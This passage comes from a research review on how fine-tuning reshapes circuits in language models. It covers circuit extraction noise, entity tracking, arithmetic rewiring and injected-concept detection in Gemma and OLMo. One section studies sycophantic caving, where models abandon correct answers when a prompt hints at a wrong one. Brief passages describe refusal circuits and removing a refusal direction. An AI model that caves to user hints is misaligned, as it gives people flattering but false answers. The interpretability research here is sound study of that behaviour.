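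The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a node to a later one that can read its output. Since every node adds its output to the residual stream, almost any later node can read it, so there are far more edges than nodes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges among the roughly 400 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. A circuit is a small subset of these edges that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model.

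To measure an edge's effect, researchers use activation patching. Suppose the task is to choose a verb after "The book on the table". They run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, "The books on the table", and save the activations. They then run the clean prompt again, but give one component $v$ the output that an earlier component $u$ produced on the corrupted prompt. The edge's effect is the resulting change in some measure $M$, such as the probability of "is" minus that of "are":

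$$S(u \to v) = M(\text{clean run with } u \to v \text{ patched}) - M(\text{clean run})$$

If $M$ falls sharply, $v$ was using $u$'s output to choose the verb. Testing every edge this way is slow, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates all the effects at once from gradients and keeps the top $k$ edges as the circuit. To check the result, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains.

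A circuit can be new even if all its components are old. Suppose one head fetches the 61 in "61 − 45", another fetches the 45, and a later MLP can subtract but responds only to the first head. If fine-tuning changes the MLP's input weights so that it also responds to the second head, the model gains a subtraction circuit without gaining a component. However, the path between the second head and the MLP already existed before fine-tuning. A "new edge" is one whose measured effect has risen above a cut-off, so it may have had a weaker effect before.

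### The same heads, working better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, examined how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A prompt places seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The base model answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat and FLoat, reach 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes. A third, Vicuna, fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, reaches 67%.

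The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model, which they divided into four groups. The first group collects information about the structure of the text, the second determines the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth retrieves the object at that position. To confirm that the second and third groups carry a position, they took a prompt whose answer was its first object and replaced these heads' outputs with those from another prompt whose answer was its third object. The model then tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

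Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. With only those 72 heads intact, Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%, both better than the entire base model, while random sets of heads scored about 1%. They conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism.

However, the old circuit accounts for less than half of the gain. Its accuracy rose by 7 points in Goat, while the full model's rose by 16. When the researchers extracted circuits from Goat and FLoat directly, each had 175 heads and contained most of the original 72. The circuit had more than doubled in size, but its mechanism was functionally unchanged because the added heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

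To locate the gain, the researchers patched activations between models, running the base model on a prompt and replacing the outputs of selected heads with those the fine-tuned model produced on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and doing the same for the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but substantial improvement. The base model's later layers could evidently use the fine-tuned heads' outputs as they were. These results are less informative about where the weights changed, because fetching the object is the circuit's last step and the outputs of those heads already include the benefit of any improvement in earlier layers.

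### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain and colleagues had more control over what their models could do before fine-tuning. Besides using the compiled letter-counter described earlier, they trained small transformers to count letters, with b as the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the examples. They then fine-tuned each model to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, a shortcut again gave the right answer, in this case counting a and adding one.

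When b had been rare in pretraining, the models relied on this shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. When b had been more common, they learned to count it properly, as long as some training strings broke the pattern. Pruning 5 to 15 neurons from a model that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate largely restored its ability to count a. Retraining on the old task took 100 to 1,000 steps for models that had seen b often and about 3,000 for those that had rarely seen it, compared with 4,500 for a control model first trained to count b.

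The researchers repeated the retraining test on models for writing children's stories that they had fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Two of these models still wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models' rates rose to 56% and 44%, and the control's rose to 31%. The two models had evidently kept some of their earlier ability to write twists despite the fine-tuning.

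### When the model starts out bad at the task

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier circuit studies for often choosing tasks the model could already do. For example, GPT-2 passes one popular test, working out which of two people receives an object, about 98% of the time before any fine-tuning, so there is little for fine-tuning to build. Wang and Hu's team instead chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B did poorly and fine-tuned it directly on each one.

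| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% |

They extracted a circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges each time, and used examples held out from fine-tuning. To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged:

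$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{1}{n\,|C_0|}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |C_t \,\triangle\, C_{t-1}|$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of nodes or edges in the circuit at checkpoint $t$, and $\triangle$ gives the members found in only one of the two sets. This rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting components.

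The pattern held for full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient methods, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B. To check the extraction method, the researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the examples and extracted the circuits again. The trained models' circuits changed much less than those of a randomly initialized network. The circuits are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but a random network is a low standard for stability. The check doesn't show how many of the edges that changed during fine-tuning would have changed without fine-tuning.

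### How much would change without fine-tuning?

To estimate that, one can extract a circuit twice from the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with the method that Wang and colleagues used. They resampled the examples 100 times for each of three models and three simple tasks. The average overlap between two circuits, meaning the edges they shared divided by all the edges in either, was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size with overlap $J$, the share of one circuit's edges missing from the other is

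$$1-\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

which is 28% here. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different extraction method on Pythia-1.4B, practically the same model as Wang and colleagues' main one. Their task was to copy a sequence of words, and drawing new words of similar frequency gave an overlap of only 0.385. At that level, 44% of the edges in one circuit are missing from the other, although neither the model nor the task has changed.

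These figures probably overstate the noise in the arithmetic study, which compared checkpoints on held-out data without deliberately resampling it. Extracting a circuit twice from one checkpoint with identical data and settings should give the same edges. But any training changes the scores a little, and edges close to the 5% cut-off will cross it. An edge that leaves the circuit and comes back also counts twice in the formula. A better control would be to fine-tune the model by a similar amount on unrelated text and measure the change on the same arithmetic examples.

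Noise could also explain why edges change more than nodes, even if fine-tuning rewired nothing. A node normally stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If each edge had an independent 28% chance of dropping out, a head with three edges would lose all three, and so leave the circuit, only about 2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the highest rates of change in OPT 6.7B, their largest model, but extraction also tends to be noisier in larger models. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, the overlap between repeated extractions fell from 0.795 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.385 in one with 1.4 billion. Extraction also depends on the settings. When Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores and patched activations in a chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, they found a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit for the task was 0.086. They tentatively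 suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

One result suggests that the edge changes in the arithmetic study were not all noise and can identify layers where training is useful. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the original model again. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. On multiplication and division the difference was only half a point. A control that always chose middle layers would help rule out the simpler explanation that middle layers are better to train regardless of edge changes.

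### Different edges, same computation

Even when a circuit's edges really change, its computation may stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits separately for rare and common words. The circuits differed, and the ones for rare words were usually larger. But when the researchers added edges found for only one frequency range to a shared core, those edges helped with other ranges almost as much as with their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction method had apparently selected different subsets of the same redundant mechanism.

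They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests detected differences in both structure and function.

A fine-tuned model may also switch to a circuit it already used for other prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that GPT-2 Small matches verbs to subjects with different circuits depending on how the sentence is phrased. The circuits for two groups of phrasings shared almost no edges. If fine-tuning made one phrasing activate the other's circuit, comparing the circuits for that phrasing alone, before and after fine-tuning, would show almost entirely new edges, even though the circuit already existed and only the prompts that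 activate it had changed.

Swapping circuits between models would be more informative than comparing lists of edges. Researchers could run the fine-tuned model with only the base circuit's edges active, as Prakash and colleagues did with heads. If accuracy stayed high, the new edges would be largely redundant. If accuracy collapsed and restoring a few new edges recovered it, those edges would be good candidates for a new circuit, particularly if the base model couldn't do the task any other way.

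### An old circuit with a new trigger

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin followed a circuit through successive stages of post-training. They studied cases where a model answers a question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three chat models, they reset eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint, which reversed 69–92% of the switches across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

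In plain text, the base models caved often, and post-training significantly reduced caving in four of six models. Testing base and chat models in chat format makes post-training appear to cause caving, because most of the base models could barely answer the questions in that format and so had few correct answers to abandon. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into a chat model made little difference. Unlike the patching between models used for Llama-7B, this changes a head's weights without importing the results of earlier layers. But it covers only some of the weights, and the copied heads still received input from the chat model's other layers.

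Fine-tuning the base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it cave in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found in Llama's official chat model reversed 54–73% of the new switches. Even without training, putting eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69% on a set of questions where a chat model caves. The circuit was evidently already present, and the chat format came to trigger it.

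Reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two pairs of models, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For "I think" hints, this moved the effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Attention patterns determine which tokens a head takes information from, so much of the change was in how strongly existing parts were connected. The first controls for one pair were inconclusive because some random sets of layers moved the effect as much, but those sets included a layer containing an important head of the circuit. New random sets that avoided such layers moved the effect by less than 30%.

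### Does starting ability predict the outcome?

These studies suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit when the base model can already do the task, as with entity tracking and caving, and rewires the model when it can't, as with arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Sixing Chen and others, who found that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B share heads that carry a user's stated opinion, and that post-training strengthens these heads.

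The comparison is badly confounded. Goat and FLoat improved at entity tracking without training on it, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on the tasks they tested. The two studies also used different models and extraction methods, and one compared heads while the other mostly compared edges. Entity tracking also changed a great deal when measured by nodes, going from 72 heads to 175. The arithmetic tasks could be a fairer test because their starting accuracies range from 10% to 47%, but Wang and colleagues do not analyse whether lower starting accuracy goes with more rewiring.

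Jain and colleagues varied the starting point, and their results complicate the rule. In models that had rarely counted b before, fine-tuning often made a small change on top of the ability to count a instead of building a new counter, because that was enough to fit the training data. The outcome may depend on whether the base model has any ability that solves the fine-tuning examples, even if it's the wrong one for the task. When no such shortcut was available and the learning rate was high enough, fine-tuning changed the compiled model's attention patterns more.

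Starting accuracy is also hard to measure. The caving experiments show that a base model can seem to lack a behaviour in one prompt format but readily produce it in another. Some of the arithmetic prompts asked Pythia, which had no instruction training, to "provide only the final answer". Its low scores may partly reflect that wording, and retesting it with worked examples in the prompt would show how much.

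Other 2026 studies suggest that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the training method and on how a model does a task, as well as on how well it does it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model kept less of its base circuit as it got better at a new task, which agrees with the rule. But when both methods reached their best scores on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning. A head's importance in the base model hardly predicted how much either method changed it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the pretraining curriculum determined whether small models used the same component or different ones for two copying tasks. Later training to refuse one task was more likely to make a model refuse the other if the tasks shared circuitry.

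There is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning reuses circuits for behaviours the base model already shows, but only weak evidence that it builds new circuits when the base model starts out poor at a task. A direct test could use checkpoints from a single pretraining run, which share an architecture but differ in how well they do the task. Researchers would fine-tune each checkpoint on the same data, extract circuits several times before and after, and check whether the circuits differ more between the two models than between repeated extractions from the same model. They would also need a task that no prompt could get the base model to do, such as, possibly, detecting a concept that an experimenter has injected into its activations.

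## A circuit the base model appears to lack: detecting injected concepts

Neither pretraining nor ordinary post-training explicitly trains a language model to detect that someone has added a concept's direction to its activations. If a chat model can detect this and its base model can't, post-training may have built a circuit that pretraining did not. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened in Gemma 3 27B. This is one of the best-supported claims of new circuitry so far, although the paper's tests of the base model leave much unresolved.

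### The injection task

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the task with Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers first compute a direction for a concept such as bread. In Macar and colleagues' version, this is the model's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" minus its average activation for 100 unrelated words. The researchers then start a new conversation and tell the model that they will inject a "thought" into its activations on half the trials. On each trial, they either add a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer or add nothing, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Another language model judges the answer.

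When a concept was injected at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It often reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

Naming the concept is easier to explain than saying "yes". Adding the bread direction late in the network makes "bread" a likely next word, so a model that has already said "yes" may name the concept just because of that effect. But "yes" has nothing to do with bread, so to say it, the model has to respond to the presence of a disturbance.

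Experiments also show differences between detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. Chat Gemma detected injections best when they came in the middle layers, but its ability to name the concept kept improving towards the late layers. Macar and colleagues tested naming by starting the model's answer with a claim of detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried 821 concepts on two much larger open models and found that the models could often tell that something had happened but could not reliably identify what.

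Detection is therefore the better test for a new circuit. A useful score is the difference

$$D = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no injection})$$

which is zero for a model whose answers don't depend on the injection.

### When detection appears in training

Base Gemma produced reports of detecting a thought about as often without an injection (42.3% of trials) as with one (about 40%). The chat version produced no such reports without an injection and detected about 38% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts. Its detection rate varied by concept, from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

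OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints for each stage of post-training. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both raised many false alarms and did not distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one. False alarms almost disappeared after DPO, and $D$ rose to 9.8 percentage points.

To find out which aspect of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the supervised checkpoint with different training objectives. They made one pass over 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers from OLMo's own preference data. Most of the scores have margins of error of 1 to 4 points.

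| Training | $D$, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (the supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without its usual comparison to a frozen copy of the model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| Supervised training on the better answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised training on the worse answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with the preferences randomly shuffled | +0.6 |
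| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Standard DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

Training the model to imitate the better answers barely changed the score, while training it to contrast them with worse ones raised the score above zero. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Leaving out any one of eight kinds of data still gave a score between 8.3 and 14.2, and multilingual pairs alone gave 14.9, so training examples about the model's own thoughts were evidently unnecessary.

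Some of the gap between the supervised and DPO models may come from the scoring, because the judge counts an incoherent answer as a failure to detect. If a model says "yes" half the time whether or not a concept is injected, and injections garble a fifth of its answers, it will score −10 points even though its coherent answers show no sensitivity to the injection. A model that never raises a false alarm can't score below zero. DPO with shuffled preferences also raised the score by about 12 points, nearly half as much as standard DPO did, even though it had no consistent preference to learn. Neither the scoring nor the shuffled-preference result explains how standard DPO reached a clearly positive score.

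The evidence that DPO explains detection is weaker for Gemma. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to base Gemma, the best of three settings scored +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the official chat model. Google's post-training presumably includes other data or stages that matter. The evidence about training stages comes mainly from OLMo, the evidence about the circuit comes from Gemma, and no experiment shows that DPO builds that circuit.

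### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the circuit in chat Gemma, Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of 62. They then replaced the output of one later component at a time with its average on trials without an injection. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised claims of detection when they copied its output from an injected trial into a trial without an injection. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

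They broke down the MLPs' computation with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. For each learned unit $f$, they measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no":

$$s_f = a_f\; d_f\cdot(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

Here $a_f$ is the unit's activation, $d_f$ is the direction it writes, and $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the directions that raise the output scores of "yes" and "no". The gate features are the 200 units with the most negative scores, which push the output most strongly towards "no".

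Many gates are most active when there is no injection, and they become less active as the injection grows stronger. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate fires just before an emphatic "no", as in "heck no" or "can't say no". When Macar and colleagues reset the gates on injected trials to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected values on trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the 200 units that push hardest towards "yes" had no such effect. The model seems to report an injection mainly because the injection weakens the gates that otherwise lead it to say "no".

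That something is a much larger group of units, the evidence carriers, most of them in the layers just after the injection. Their activation rises with the strength of the injection, and their output inhibits the gates. One carrier that usually responds to geological terms fires when the injected concept is granite, while others respond more generally to things like interjections. In simplified form, a gate's activation is

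$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_i w_i c_i\Big)$$

where $b$ is its default level, $c_i$ is the activation of carrier $i$, and $w_i$ is how strongly that carrier inhibits it. Without an injection the carriers are quiet, the gate stays near $b$, and the model says "no". An injection in any of many directions activates some of the carriers and lowers $g$.

The evidence for the carriers is weaker than for the gates. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activation on injected trials, but the researchers had selected carriers partly for inhibiting the gates. They had to reset about 441,000 units, or 7% of all the transcoder units in the layers they studied, to bring detection down from 38.6% to 13.8%. Only a small share of units is active on any token, so a group this large may contain much of what the injection changed. This makes it hard to tell whether the carriers form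 a specialized detector or are just the ordinary effects of adding a concept.

### Is the injection just a push towards "yes"?

Injected directions might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, where injections raised the score of "yes" as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Chat Gemma's lack of false alarms doesn't rule out this explanation, because false alarms are counted in trials without an injection, where nothing pushes the model towards "yes".

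Macar and colleagues reply that no single direction can account for detection in Gemma. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two concepts in both directions, such as bread minus trees and then trees minus bread. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of these pairs. If detection depended only on how far the activation had moved along a "yes" direction, opposite injections could not both have triggered it.

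In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. They also asked unrelated questions as a control. The probability of "yes" rose by up to 39 points for questions about the injection, but by less than 0.2 points for factual questions with an obvious answer. It rose by up to 26 points for questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be a general influence on uncertain answers.

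Researchers can also rule out a general push towards "yes" by asking a question that isn't answered with "yes" or "no". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked three smaller chat models to pick the token or say that there was no injection. The models chose the right token 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

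Zou and colleagues also found a different mechanism. In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers combined the middle heads' outputs from one trial with the later heads' outputs from another, in which the injection was at a different token. The models named the token from the later heads' trial about 38–40% of the time and the token from the middle heads' trial 3–5% of the time. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attention head mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference, since reporting a position requires moving information between tokens, which only attention can do. The tools may also contribute, as Zou and colleagues point out that a transcoder only approximates the original computation. Both teams describe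 a stage that controls whether the model reports anything, but they disagree about which components carry it out.

### How strong is the evidence that the circuit is absent?

Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as absent from base models, but they looked for it inside only one, Gemma. When they repeated the component-by-component replacements there, no attention or MLP layer had a meaningful effect on detection. They estimated the detection rate from next-token probabilities to save computation. Using the same experiment on chat Gemma with its refusal direction removed, they again identified the layer-45 MLP, so the method could find the circuit in a modified model.

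This result adds little to the behavioural finding, though. Base Gemma claims to detect an injected concept equally often with and without an injection, so there is no difference to trace to any component. Replacing components would give the same result even if the base model had most of the circuit but did not connect it to the answer.

They also measured the activity of three gates at different injection strengths, using ten concepts. In the chat model, each gate was most active at zero strength and less active as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. In the base model, this peak was "substantially weaker" for the two gates at layer 45 and absent for the one at layer 50. So two of the three gates already showed some of this response before post-training.

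Both models' gates were measured with a transcoder trained on the chat model, which makes the units comparable but may miss a base-model feature whose direction has since rotated. There is also reason to expect a weaker peak in base Gemma, because the gates are active when the model is about to say "no" and base Gemma has no firm tendency to give that answer to this question. Its gates may therefore start at a lower level and have less room to fall, even if the carriers could inhibit them just as strongly.

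A more direct test would change the carriers in both models and check whether the gates respond, which is the standard set earlier for a new circuit. Macar and colleagues report this experiment only for the chat model. They also did not trace the circuit through OLMo's checkpoints, and acknowledge that they have not identified how post-training causes the change.

### What the base model may already sense

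Evidence from the same OLMo model suggests that the ability to detect a disturbance comes first. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations of one by adding random noise or setting random entries to zero, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When they compared only the two possible answers, base OLMo-3.1-32B was almost always right at suitable disturbance strengths. In earlier checkpoints, accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and began to rise at the end of the first stage. The later midtraining stage may have improved it further, perhaps helped by the instruction data typical of that stage.

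The base model answered at chance when it was shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. After supervised fine-tuning, it said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then made it say "yes" less often, both to this question and to questions with no right answer, such as how a coin had landed, but did not reduce its sensitivity to the disturbance. So the base model could already detect this kind of disturbance, supervised fine-tuning connected that ability to the yes-or-no answer, and DPO added a tendency to say "no" when unsure.

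The same sequence may not hold for injected concepts. Macar and colleagues found no discrimination after supervised fine-tuning, and detecting random noise may depend on other mechanisms. When Zou and colleagues replaced concept directions with random ones of the same length, their models could no longer locate the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that random noise had almost no effect on their model's answers. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, a much broader change than adding one vector at one layer.

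A new default of "no" could not by itself explain the change in Gemma. If a model says "yes" whenever some internal measure of disturbance passes a threshold, raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections. If the model says "yes" on about 40% of trials whether or not there is an injection, its measure contains no usable information, and no threshold will produce 38% detection without false alarms. Post-training must at least have connected the answer to some signal that distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one. The base model may already have had that signal, but we can't tell from its yes-or-no answers.

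### Built or assembled?

One reason to think post-training built something new is that the base model couldn't tell whether a concept had been injected, so there was no such ability to amplify. Supervised training on the better answers didn't create the ability, although the model saw the same text. The chat model's detection also depends on many directions that act together on a common set of gates, which is more than one old feature becoming stronger. And if base Gemma's later layers do not use the carriers to lower the gates, then the connection between them is new, even if the carriers and gates already existed.

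The lack of training on this task is at least as much evidence that the detector's parts already existed as that DPO built a new circuit, though it is sometimes used to argue for a new circuit. The preference pairs contained no injections, so DPO did not directly train the model to detect them, and a detector that appears anyway is easier to explain if most of its parts were already there. Pretraining could have produced such parts, because a model that recognizes unusual text can adjust its predictions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but ask whether they represent their own internal states or only react to something irregular. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which summarizes their findings, models can't reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of their input text. Pretraining seems more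 likely to produce a general sensitivity to irregularity than a special mechanism for monitoring the model's own activations.

The small amount of training also suggests that fine-tuning assembles the circuit from existing features. One pass through 5,000 pairs was enough for OLMo to learn to detect injected concepts, even when Macar and colleagues started from the base model. The adapter's size is weaker evidence, because they used rank 64 on every linear layer, which leaves room for many new directions.

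They also trained a single vector to add to an MLP's output at layer 29 of chat Gemma, using 400 concepts and example responses that reported an injection only when there was one. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. A fixed vector can't carry information about whether there was an injection, so chat Gemma must already have been able to compute this, including on many trials where it would normally say "no". The vector also suppressed the top gate and shifted much of the computation to the last few layers, so the original circuit is not the only way the model can detect injections.

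Removing the refusal direction had a similar effect, raising detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, with a 7.3% false alarm rate. Post-training seems both to create this ability and to suppress much of it. Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better when trained to avoid refusals.

Both interventions used the chat model, so they can't show what the base model could do before post-training. They do show that a model's ordinary answers can be misleading, as does an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Without help, the probability that their Qwen chat model would answer "yes" was only 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But when they translated its intermediate activations into words, they found that on injected trials "yes" became very likely several layers before the output, and the last layers then suppressed it. Adding a document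 that explained how a model might detect injections raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% on injected trials, compared with 0.8% without an injection. A base model that answers at chance could also have a signal in its earlier layers that doesn't appear in its answers.

The most informative next experiment would be to train the single vector on base Gemma. If the base model then detected new concepts with few false alarms, it must already have computed whether a concept was injected, and post-training would only have exposed the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because one vector might not be enough to connect an existing signal to the answer. Researchers would then need to activate the carriers directly in base Gemma, using a prompt that makes "no" its usual answer so that the gates have room to fall. If the carriers respond to injections but do not lower the gates,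 post-training built the connection. If nothing in the base model responds differently to an injected concept than to the same concept in ordinary text, the chat model's detector may include new features as well. For now, the results best fit a new connection between mostly old parts, but this interpretation depends heavily on evidence from other kinds of disturbance.

### Other candidates

Refusal may involve a similar circuit. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a researcher describes a single attention head in Qwen3-8B that is necessary for refusal, although it contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. Disabling it weakened several later heads by 5–26%. The researcher reports the same arrangement in 12 models and says that, in related work, base models already represented sensitive content before post-training connected it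 to refusal. If this account is right, preference optimization produces both refusal and injection detection by connecting existing representations to a new response.

Training models directly to detect injected concepts can make them much better at it. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa did this with low-rank adapters, and that the best model detected new concepts 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. In these models, successive layers turned different injected directions towards a shared "detection" direction. The training may have built a new circuit, or it may have strengthened the one ordinary chat models already have. Comparing how the same layers transform injected directions before and after this training would help tell which.
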